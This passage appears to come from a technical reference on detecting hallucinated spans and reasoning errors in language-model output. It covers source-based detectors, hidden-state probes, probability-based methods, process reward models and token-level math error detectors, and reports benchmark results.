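A detector can also be a generative language model that reads the source and answer, then lists the unsupported words. KR Labs, the company behind LettuceDetect, released one with 2 billion parameters. In an example on its model card, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, the source says that France is in Europe and that its capital is Paris. The answer adds that the population is 2 million. The detector returns the unsupported text and its error type, and software searches the answer for that text to find its position.

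The list has no error score for each token, so a user can't adjust a threshold to get more or fewer flags. The boundaries of the flagged text can also vary. In the card's example, the same model is run on the same answer with two software packages, and it flags "Its population is 2 million." with one but only "2 million" with the other.

Some of these detectors write out their reasoning before listing the spans they flag, which makes them more accurate but slower. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for overlap with RAGTruth's human marks. Its span F1 on the test answers was 63.3, compared with 58.9 for the larger version of LettuceDetect and 42.9 for GPT-5 with a prompt. It writes about 1,700 tokens per check, while an encoder writes none. GPT-5 found 71 percent of the marked text, more than either trained detector, but only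 31 percent of what it flagged was marked. Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the trained detectors probably reflects the annotators' habits about where a span begins and ends, which the trained detectors could learn from thousands of examples and GPT-5 could not.

### Code, tool output and structured documents

The detectors described so far learned mainly from ordinary prose. Programming assistants work from other kinds of source, such as code repositories or test output. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues published a benchmark for such sources, with 74,285 new examples drawn from code, developer tool output, research papers, README files (the introductory pages of software projects) and Wikipedia articles with their headings and tables intact.

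Each example starts from a correct answer. For code, that answer is the fix that programmers made for a reported problem. In half of the examples, a language model then inserts a small error, and the label covers only the words that changed. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for instance, the label "wrong" covers only the invented name `set_active_device`.

A correct fix often uses functions defined elsewhere, and without those definitions a detector can't distinguish real functions from invented ones. The researchers therefore added the missing definitions to the source, using the version of the code from when the problem was reported. They also reviewed all 2,038 code test examples with help from a language model and kept 2,015.

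The table gives span F1 for three detectors. KR Labs' generative model and a smaller encoder were trained on the benchmark's training examples. The third, gpt-oss-120b, is a general-purpose model with about 120 billion parameters and was used with only a prompt.

| Kind of source | Generative detector, 2 billion parameters | Encoder, 307 million parameters | gpt-oss-120b with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
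| README files | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

On code, the larger of the original LettuceDetect models scored 0.17. A prompt written specially for code raised gpt-oss-120b to 0.21, and the best prompted model, Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion parameters, reached 0.22. These detectors mostly failed by flagging too much. A correct fix contains new lines that the user asked for but that appear nowhere in the repository, and the detectors treated many of those lines as unsupported. A later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck flagged every answer, so it did not distinguish answers with errors from correct ones. Because half the answers contain errors, it still had a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.67 for whole answers.

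A detector has to check new code against the request as well as the repository. Code that adds a side effect nobody asked for can be an error even if every function it calls exists.

Much of the new detectors' lead probably comes from their training data. The encoder scored 0.51, while the larger version of the original LettuceDetect, a slightly bigger model of the same type, scored 0.17. The generative detector scored only 0.09 higher than the encoder. The training and test errors also came from the same process, which favours detectors trained on the benchmark. Kovács and colleagues caution that most of the labels are synthetic and that the benchmark doesn't measure how often real assistants make such mistakes. KR Labs reports that vLLM Semantic Router now includes the detectors.

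### Pointing to the evidence

A flag on "1950" tells a reader that something is wrong, but the reader still has to search the source for the right date. In August 2026 Yamada and Arase, in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, described a detector that also points to the relevant words in the source. It hides one token of the answer at a time and tests whether the source can fill the gap:

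1. Software replaces the token with a blank, and an encoder reads the source together with the rest of the answer.
2. The encoder's numbers for the blank are compared with its numbers for every token in the source, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
3. The source token with the highest similarity is the proposed evidence.
4. If that similarity is below 0.68, the software flags the answer token.

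Training on RAGTruth raises the similarity for supported text and lowers it for unsupported text, without needing labels that show which source words match which answer words.

In one test answer, the generator wrote that a disability law applies to employers with "twenty or more" employees, but the source says "four to fifteen". The detector matched "twenty" to "four" with a similarity of 0.47 and flagged it. In another, the generator wrote that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws, but according to the source it opposes them. The similarity was 0.79, so the detector missed the error.

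The second result is typical. The detector found 76 to 83 percent of the text that annotators had marked as additions to the source, but only 16 to 18 percent of the text that contradicted it. Yamada and Arase suggest that a contradiction usually has a closely related passage in the source, so the similarity is high. Contradictions are also hard to catch because the blank hides the word being tested. If "1950" is one token, the detector would give it the same score as "1889" in the same place, so any warning has to come from the rest of the answer.

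The method found more errors than LettuceDetect in answers to questions, with a recall of 83 percent against 62, but its F1 was lower, at 54.8 against 64.4. Its F1 was also lower in summaries, at 40.3 against 44.6. The method is slower too, because the encoder has to process the source again for every token in the answer.

The pointers are more useful. One of the researchers checked 700 words by hand. The detector accepted 455 of the 588 correct words (77 percent) with a first choice that was either the exact evidence or a word in a relevant sentence. The same was true of only 5 of the 41 words that contradicted the source. The method is therefore better at showing where a correct statement comes from than what a wrong one should have been.

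### When the source is missing or wrong

None of these detectors can check a statement without a source. If a model's response gives Einstein's birth year as 1900 and no database or search result is available, HaluGate has nothing to compare the year with. It marks the response as factual but unverified, which doesn't mean it found the response correct. A source on the wrong subject makes a true answer look unsupported.

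A false source is harder to notice. The prompt for KR Labs' generative detector describes the source as "the only trusted evidence", and the other detectors' training labels rest on the same assumption. If the database wrongly gave 1950 as the year the Eiffel Tower was built, a detector working as intended would approve an answer that repeated the mistake. If the generator gave the correct year instead, HaluGate's inference model should label the answer a contradiction and assign the highest severity.

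Adding documents doesn't necessarily help. Under MiniCheck's rule, a sentence passes if any one document supports it, so a single false document can let an error through even when several others are correct. GauntletScore is designed to search the web and public records in ordinary use and to give some kinds of source more weight than others. Hobbs and Hinson turned these functions off for the benchmark, which supplies the text for each claim, so GauntletScore's result of 79.5 percent is no evidence that it can recognise a false source.

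## How does a detector find false facts without a source?

People often ask a language model a question without supplying a document. If the generator then states that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1950, a detector has no supplied source to check the date against. It can search for evidence, or it can rely on what a language model has already learned, including signs of uncertainty in the model's computations.

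### Searching for evidence on every claim

Obeso and colleagues describe how FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) check an answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, software retrieves evidence for each claim from an outside source, and a model judges the claim against that evidence. This method can catch an error even when the generator stated it confidently.

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches and several calls to a language model. If a long answer contains 40 claims, and each takes three searches and one judgement, the system makes 160 requests to check the answer. It also can't extract claims until a sentence is complete, so it can't flag a wrong name as the generator writes it.

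Obeso and colleagues had Claude look up the names, dates and citations in thousands of answers, then trained a detector on the resulting labels. The detector does not need to search when it is used.

### A probe on the generator's hidden states

Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers instead of its text. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an error score:

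p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here h is the token's hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2 for the token "1950", the error score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. The hidden state comes from a layer 95 percent of the way through the model, or layer 76 in a model with 80 layers.

The generator has to compute its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can score each token as soon as it appears. But each hidden state reflects only the text up to that token, so the probe can't use later words to judge an earlier one, as the encoders in the previous section can.

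A more accurate version adds low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Training them together with the probe makes the hidden states of true and false entities easier to tell apart. But the generator uses the same layers to write its text, so the adapters can also change what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for changing the generator's token probabilities. When this penalty made up half of the training objective, an adapter probe on Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUC of 0.89, and GPT-4.1 rated the modified model's answers better than the original's 52.8 percent of the time.

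### Why the highest-scoring token matters

Claude labelled whole phrases, but often only part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be in the last token, "02". If every token in the phrase has the label 1, ordinary training also pushes up the scores of "born" and "in", which appear in countless true statements. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum over all tokens of cᵢ × penalty(yᵢ, pᵢ)) + ω × (sum over labelled spans of penalty(yₛ, highest p in the span))

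The penalty is the cross-entropy from the section on training examples, where y is the label and p is the error score. The factor cᵢ is 10 for tokens in a labelled span and 1 for all others. Tokens outside the spans count as correct, and their low weight keeps them from dominating the training. It also keeps the penalty small when the probe flags an error that Claude overlooked.

Suppose that "born in 2002" is false and the probe gives its four tokens scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Before weighting, the token penalties add up to 8.4, almost all of it from the three low-scoring tokens. The span penalty is only 0.1, because it depends only on the highest score. If the phrase is true, the same scores produce a span penalty of 2.3, which falls only if the highest score is lowered. The span term therefore lets the probe give a high score to just the informative token in a false phrase, while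 requiring every token in a true phrase to score low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Early on, the token term provides a training signal at every position, and later the span term focuses training on the relevant tokens.

### How well the probe works

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on long factual answers to LongFact prompts, medical answers (HealthBench), short trivia answers (TriviaQA) and solutions to mathematics problems (MATH). They gave each entity the highest score of any token in it. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

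| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Token entropy measures how widely the generator spread its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how widely it spreads over different meanings. To compute it for an entity, software cuts the answer off just before the entity and has the generator continue ten times. GPT-4.1 groups continuations that imply each other, and the score is

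semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If all ten give 1889 as the year the tower was built, the entropy is 0. If seven give 1889 and three give 1950, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

On LongFact, sampling ten extra continuations gave no better AUC than token entropy, which needs none. This is probably because a long answer can continue correctly in many ways. After "The tower was designed by", for example, the generator might name any of several engineers who worked on it. These continuations differ in meaning, so the entropy across them is high even though they are all true.

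The adapter probe found 72 percent of the hallucinated entities on LongFact when its threshold was set to flag 10 percent of the correct ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the linear probe found 65 percent and semantic entropy found 39 percent. In an answer with 80 correct and 20 hallucinated entities, the adapter probe would find about 14 of the hallucinated entities and wrongly flag 8 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance not good enough for high-stakes use.

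These tests are also somewhat easier than real use, because Claude had already picked out the entities to be scored, so false alarms on other words didn't count. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, which favours the probes over the untrained entropy measures.

Training on the same labels doesn't explain the whole lead, though. Obeso and colleagues also asked each generator whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, and training the generators on labelled sentences improved it only slightly. The hidden states apparently contain information that is missing from the models' answers to that question.

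The medical result is good evidence that the probe works on new subjects, because its training included no HealthBench answers. The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Solutions have no entities to score, so each solution's score was that of its highest-scoring token, and the test measured whether this score predicted a wrong final answer. Longer solutions have more chances to include a high-scoring token, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may explain part of the result. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the linear probe on mathematics (0.85 against 0.84).

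Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but they can't fully replace them as training data. On long text, linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long text, regardless of the number of training examples. On short answers, probes trained on long text trailed those trained on short answers by less than 0.05. The trivia data may be too clean to prepare a probe for long text, because each answer contributes a single entity and Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the generator got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

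### Judging another model's text

A probe trained on one model can check text written by another. Software feeds the finished answer through the probe's model, which computes hidden states for every token as if it were writing the answer itself, and the probe scores those states. This method can check text from a commercial model whose hidden states are not available, but it requires running another model.

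Obeso and colleagues trained adapter probes on five models and tested each on text from the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own text. This suggests that the probe relies mostly on what any capable reader could notice in the text, rather than on the generating model's internal uncertainty. A model that has learned when the Eiffel Tower was built can detect that 1950 is wrong, whoever wrote it. Some warning signs, such as a very precise figure about an obscure subject, don't require knowing the right answer.

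Detection still depends partly on the knowledge stored in the probe's underlying model. Probes on larger models were better detectors, although their adapters were also larger, which may explain part of the difference. All the probes found errors more easily in text from smaller models than in text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text contains correct facts that a smaller model never learned, so a probe on the smaller model can't distinguish them from inventions.

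In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) asked whether an outside model could find errors better than the generator itself. Their classifiers read hidden states from ten parts of a model and label each token as the start of a wrong span, its continuation or neither. They scored detection of the starts by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative than the area under the ROC curve when errors are rare. Random guessing would score about the base rate, which is the share of tokens that start a wrong span.

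When SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) generated the text, classifiers on its own hidden states scored up to 0.36, and a classifier on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) scored 0.47. Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so this difference doesn't show that it helps to check text with a model other than the one that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore had the smaller SmolLM2 check answers written by Mistral-7B. The best classifier on SmolLM2 scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own hidden states and 0.005 for random guessing.

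This is weak evidence that the smaller outside model is better. The test text contained only 57 starts of wrong spans, each classifier was trained once, and two of the five types of classifier did better on Mistral's own hidden states. Scores also depend on choices that should matter little. In a separate test on SmolLM2's own text, replacing the carefully selected layers with random ones raised one classifier's score from 0.33 to 0.38, a larger change than the difference between SmolLM2 and Mistral.

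The Mistral answers came from RAGTruth, where an error is a statement that the supplied source doesn't support, so they don't test whether a small model can recognise false facts from memory. The study is consistent with Obeso and colleagues' finding that an outside model can match the generator, but it doesn't show that outside models are generally better.

### Using only output probabilities

Many commercial services hide the model's internal numbers but return the probability of each token it writes. The simplest detector flags tokens with a low probability. Yeh and colleagues tested this approach on HalluEntity, their collection of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 with the hallucinated entities marked. They found in 2025 that methods based on single-token probabilities flag too much. For example, a correct but rare surname can have a low probability.

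Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, reduce this problem by scoring neighbouring words together. Their method needs no training:

1. Software joins the tokens into complete words and averages the token probabilities within each word.
2. It averages these values for every pair of neighbouring words.
3. The response's risk is the negative logarithm of the lowest pair average.

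A single surprising word raises the risk much less than a surprising phrase does. If a rare surname has a probability of 0.02 and the words on either side have 0.98, the lowest average for a pair of neighbouring words is 0.50 and the risk is 0.69. If two neighbouring words both have a probability of 0.02, the risk is 3.9.

In one RAGTruth answer, Llama-2 wrote that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although the passages it was given said that India had opposed American involvement. The least probable pair of adjacent words was "opposed Indian". Its risk score was 5.89, higher than for almost all comparable answers. That score corresponds to an average probability of 0.003, so both words must have been very unlikely. Perplexity, which averages over the whole response, ranked the same answer as less risky than most.

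The method is less reliable than this example suggests. Its average AUC was about 0.80 on four sets of questions with known answers, compared with 0.75 for the lowest single token. On RAGTruth its AUC was only 0.59, though the lowest single token did worse than chance, at 0.43. Among the 411 RAGTruth responses with errors, the selected pair overlapped a human-marked error only 14 percent of the time, so the method is a poor guide to which words are wrong, though it may help to decide which answers to check. Averaging over whole sentences instead of two words raised the AUC on RAGTruth to 0.67 but did much worse on the question sets.

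In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) train a detector on more of the available probabilities. For each token, it receives the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, plus five measures derived from them, such as how evenly the model divided probability among the alternatives. The detector is a small network with 5 million parameters that reads the whole sequence in both directions. It averages the 15 percent of positions with the strongest internal signal to produce one score for the response. It doesn't mark individual spans, and Shapiro and colleagues leave that to future work.

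The pattern of probabilities over the response was important. Classifiers given only summary statistics of the probabilities reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.43, while HALT reached 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for responses with errors and the F1 for responses without them. The smaller version of LettuceDetect, which has 30 times as many parameters as HALT, scored 0.64. A text classifier of similar size to LettuceDetect scored 0.62 when trained on the same responses as HALT, so different training data doesn't fully explain HALT's lead.

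On questions of world knowledge, HALT scored 0.77, the text classifier 0.53 and LettuceDetect 0.45. About 80 percent of these responses contained errors, and a detector that flagged every response would score about 0.44. LettuceDetect therefore provided almost no useful information, which is unsurprising because it was designed to compare an answer with a source. HALT's exact score is uncertain because the set contains few correct responses.

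A HALT detector works only with probabilities from the model it was trained on. When a detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities received Qwen 2.5-7B's instead, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 expected from random guessing. The score fell because a different model was reading the text. Like the probes, HALT can still check text written by other models, and in most of its tests Llama-3.1-8B read such text successfully. Each model distributes probability differently, so each needs its own detector, which takes minutes to train.

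### Predicting whether the generator would contradict itself

If a generator answers the same question twenty times and gives twenty different dates, most of them must be wrong. Checking for this disagreement normally requires generating all twenty answers. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict the disagreement from one answer.

To create the labels, a generator writes one main answer and twenty varied ones. A judge model splits the main answer into claims, locates each in the text and decides whether each varied answer supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

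uncertainty = contradicting answers ÷ (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If nine answers contradict the date 1950, three support it and eight give no date, the label is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. The label leaves out the eight answers that give no date. This matters in long text because a true detail may appear in only a few of the twenty answers.

The probe has about 25 million parameters, far more than the weighted sum that Obeso and colleagues use, because it also locates the start and end of each claim. It combines hidden states from three layers and uses 32 learned search slots. Each slot returns the start and end of one span, an uncertainty score and the probability that it has found a real claim. The probe feeds these first estimates back in for a second pass and discards the empty slots. Each slot sets its own boundaries, so two spans can overlap, which a system with one label per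 token can't represent. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a generator writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The uncertainty score is 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901", which is wrong because she won her first prize in 1903.

On five generators, the probe predicted contradictions among a generator's own answers with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. These figures are not comparable with Obeso and colleagues' 0.90, because they don't measure how well the probe predicts whether a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues therefore had five people judge the facts in 2,000 spans written by Qwen3-14B, and they judged 18.6 percent of the spans wrong. Removing the fifth of the spans with the highest uncertainty scores lowered the share judged wrong to 10.5 percent, while removing the same number with the highest token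 entropy lowered it to 15.2 percent.

In these figures, 186 of every 1,000 spans are wrong. Removing 200 spans leaves 84 errors in the other 800, so the removed spans contain 102 errors. If the removed spans are treated as flagged, about half of the flags are right, and they catch 55 percent of the errors. This is a useful improvement over chance, but much less impressive than an AUC above 0.9 might suggest.

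### Confident errors and false relations

Disagreement can't reveal an error that the generator makes every time. If all twenty answers date the Eiffel Tower to 1950, the SpanUQ label is 0, and training teaches the probe to treat the claim as safe. The labels can also be wrong in the other direction, since human judges found that 22 percent of spans with high uncertainty labels were correct.

Detectors based on output probabilities have the same weakness. In another of Qiao and colleagues' examples, a generator was asked how to bake hard-boiled eggs and gave an oven temperature and time that weren't in the supplied passages. Its probabilities were high throughout, and the method ranked the answer among the least risky. The pair of words with the lowest probability was the harmless opening, "Based on". Qiao and colleagues also examined all the confident errors in RAGTruth, meaning those in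 responses with perplexity no higher than that of a typical correct response. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of correct responses, the method found 9.4 percent of these errors, about as many as flagging responses at random would find.

Obeso and colleagues' probe has a better chance of catching such errors, because its labels come from web search. A wrong date that the generator repeats every time can still have the label 1, so the probe can learn warning signs other than doubt, provided the hidden states contain them. If a model has learned a popular misconception as firmly as a true fact, the probe may not be able to tell them apart. A search for evidence could still find the mistake. Zhang and colleagues propose saving money by searching only for claims with high uncertainty scores, but that would leave the confident errors unchecked.

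False relations between real things are a different problem, because a detector designed around entities has no clear place to put the flag. One phrase in Obeso and colleagues' data attributes the US Senate's failure to ratify a treaty to Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. The Senate and the senator are both real, so if he didn't block the treaty, no single name in the phrase is wrong. The span penalty makes the error harder to locate, because one high-scoring token anywhere in a false phrase satisfies it, even if that token is a correct name. Claude's labels for whole phrases do give the probe some examples of this kind, and in one legal answer the probe highlighted the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego", although San Diego is a real place.

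## How are mistakes in mathematics and code located?

Reasoning errors are harder to mark than false facts because each statement depends on earlier ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear whether they count as correct even if each looks sound by itself.

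A solution can fail even when most of its steps are right. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people checked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models to difficult mathematics problems, and judged 58 percent of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. Errors tended to appear in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps.

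There is no settled rule for marking the steps that follow an error. Min and colleagues told their human raters in one guideline to mark both an error and any later error it causes, and in another to mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake. Many other developers avoid the problem by labelling only the first wrong step. This works less well for recent models that check their own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that correct steps can follow a mistake once the model has noticed it.

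### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a detector that scores each step of a solution. It is named for its use in training, where its scores reward a generator for good steps as well as for a correct final answer. Software splits the solution into steps, often at blank lines, and puts a marker after each one. A language model reads the problem and the solution, and a small final layer produces a score between 0 and 1 at each marker, based only on the text up to that point.

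*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates a mistake at the first step that scores below 0.5. If no step does, it treats the whole solution as correct. Higher scores are better, so a step score of 0.2 corresponds to an error score of 0.8.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides process reward models (PRMs) by what their step scores mean. Some PRMs score whether the step is correct. Others estimate the chance that a solution continued from that step will end with the correct answer.

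Suppose a small model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which come to 210. It writes the four steps below. After each step, software has the model finish the solution eight times and counts the correct answers. The counts are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding in order, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. | Yes | 3 of 8 (0.375) |
| 2. It is easier to pair the numbers: 1 + 20 = 21, 2 + 19 = 21, and so on. | Yes | 8 of 8 (1.0) |
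| 3. Twenty numbers make 9 pairs. | No | 5 of 8 (0.625) |
| 4. The sum is 9 × 21 = 189. | Only the multiplication | 1 of 8 (0.125) |

The first step is correct, but it leaves fifteen more additions, and the model often makes a mistake in them. The third step is wrong, but the model usually recounts the pairs and recovers. A process reward model (PRM) that perfectly predicted how often the model succeeds from each step would therefore flag step 1 and accept step 3, whereas a perfect judge of correctness would flag step 3.

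Models often recover from mistakes in their reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which models had to continue from a wrong first step. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 to 11.4 percent for most of them, and it didn't fall at all for Qwen3-235B-A22B. An accurate estimate of that model's chance of success would therefore give almost no sign of the mistake.

### Why many PRMs learn the wrong meaning

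Continuations are a popular source of labels because they require only the correct final answer, whereas judging each step takes skilled people. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn them into labels. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. In the example, all four steps would get a hard label of 1, so the training data would not mark the error.

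The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. As *SCAN* (2025) explains, a PRM trained on these labels learns that model's potential to reach the answer, which can differ greatly from the correctness of the step. The labels are noisy too. If each continuation has a 0.5 chance of reaching the answer, a soft label based on eight continuations will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29 percent of the time.

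Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on three kinds of labels to measure the effect on error detection in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a detector has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so it isn't comparable with the F1 used elsewhere in this reference.

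| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |

Human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data. But when the PRMs had to choose the best of eight complete solutions, continuation labels did slightly better than human ones (65.9 against 64.9 percent correct). Continuation labels, which reflect eventual success, therefore have some use, but they are poor training for finding where a solution goes wrong. To address this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40 percent of the total.

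### Are step scores overconfident?

The scores that a process reward model (PRM) gives to the steps of a solution are often too high when read as chances of eventual success. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had six language models write solutions, continued each from many intermediate steps, and compared the success rates with a PRM's scores. They measured expected calibration error, which groups similar scores together and averages the gap between score and success rate, so a value of 0.25 means an average gap of 25 percentage points. The error was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME competition problems. Most deviations were overestimates.

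This is partly a difference in what the scores mean. The main PRM in the study was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to judge whether steps are correct. One of the six models, Llama-3.2-1B, solved only 0.4 percent of the AIME problems, so even its correct steps had almost no chance of leading to a correct answer. A high score for such a step is an accurate judgement of the step, even though it overestimates the model's chance of solving the problem.

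Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's final layer on measured success rates, which lowered the calibration error on AIME to 0.10 or less. This looks better than it is, because when nearly every attempt fails, a detector can get a low error by always predicting a near-zero chance of success.

In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a study of PRMs trained to predict success, so the difference in meaning doesn't arise. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error of a score into two parts:

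score − S₂ = (score − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂)

Here S₁ is the success rate of the model that produced the training labels, and S₂ is the success rate of the model now solving the problem. For a score of 0.8, with S₁ = 0.7 and S₂ = 0.4, the PRM's own error is 0.1 and the change of model adds 0.3. With the labelling model unchanged, the errors on familiar kinds of problem were centred on zero. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average. Across four benchmarks of questions with images, a standard PRM had an average calibration error of 0.26. Combining several scores, with more weight on the low ones, reduced it to 0.19.

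Calibration results are better for the chance that a step is correct than for the chance that the final answer is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) of FuturixAI tested the company's own judge model on 16,548 human-labelled steps from ProcessBench. The model's calibration error was 0.07, and adjusting its scores with 100 labelled solutions reduced this to 0.01. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also reached 0.01 after the same adjustment. Park and colleagues' figures for that PRM are not directly comparable because they used unadjusted scores, but the contrast suggests that much of the apparent overconfidence comes from treating a judgement of the step as a forecast of the final answer.

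A PRM can have a low calibration error and still miss mistakes. If 95 of 100 steps are correct, a PRM that scores every step 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95 percent of correct steps on another benchmark, PRMBench, but caught only 31 percent of wrong ones. They blame the shortage of wrong steps in training data, since 73 percent of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used human-labelled set, are correct. A PRM trained with their own method still missed 47 percent of wrong steps. Not every model in their comparison was biased toward accepting steps. GenPRM-7B caught 74 percent of wrong steps but accepted only 52 percent of correct ones.

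Continuing a solution from different points can also show whether a flag is in the right place. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions by a small model and had the model continue from just before and just after the step that their judge had flagged. It succeeded 13.3 percent of the time from before the step and 6.9 percent from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1 and 9.7 percent. The flagged steps therefore lowered the model's chance of success on average, although this doesn't show that each one was the first mistake.

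### TokenHD: a score for every token

TokenHD, which Min and colleagues published in May 2026, scores every token, so solutions don't need to be divided into steps first. Its detectors are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, retrained to return error scores without writing out reasoning. They were trained on mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini, labelled by the weighted vote of critics described earlier. Because wrong tokens were rare, the training gave them extra weight.

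The table shows results on AIME-2025. The measure is F1 over tokens for solutions with errors, and the percentage of tokens the detector left unflagged for correct solutions.

| Model | Token F1, flawed solutions | Tokens left unflagged, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion | 64.3 | 89.3 |
| TokenHD, 1.7 billion | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| TokenHD, 4 billion | 67.3 | 92.7 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | 68.9 | 95.8 |
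| Qwen3-8B before training | 48.9 | 99.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.2 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 76.1 | 100 |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B on flawed solutions with about a fiftieth of the parameters, but it raises many more false alarms. In a correct solution of 1,000 tokens, it would flag about 107, compared with 7 for QwQ-32B. Larger detectors improve mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the easier Math-500 problems, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised F1 by one point but cut the share of wrongly flagged tokens from 5.2 to 1.3 percent. The AIME figures for correct solutions are less certain, because the test has 30 problems with two solutions each, and GPT-4o-mini probably got few of them right.

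The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the F1 score measures agreement with those two models, and an error that both missed counts as correct text. The comparison also favours TokenHD. Min and colleagues had fitted the critics' weights to labels from the same two models, and about 90 percent of the weight went to o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The detectors could therefore learn where such models start and end the passages they mark as errors, while QwQ-32B had only a prompt to guide it.

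A model can find an error and still score low because it marks different words from the reference, as with the Cape Verde answer in the section on training examples. A lead of 64 to 56 therefore doesn't establish that the small detector finds more mistakes. Small differences also deserve caution because the largest detector scored an F1 of 60.7 on Math-500 in a separate test of thresholds, compared with 64.6 in the main results, and Min and colleagues don't explain the difference.

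One test compared TokenHD with process reward models (PRMs) by giving each token the PRM's score for its step. On Math-500, the largest TokenHD detector had an F1 of 64.6, compared with 34.6 for a PRM with 72 billion parameters. The test puts PRMs at a disadvantage, because a PRM that correctly flags a step also flags all the correct words in it. It doesn't show which is better at finding the first wrong step.

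### From mathematics to code

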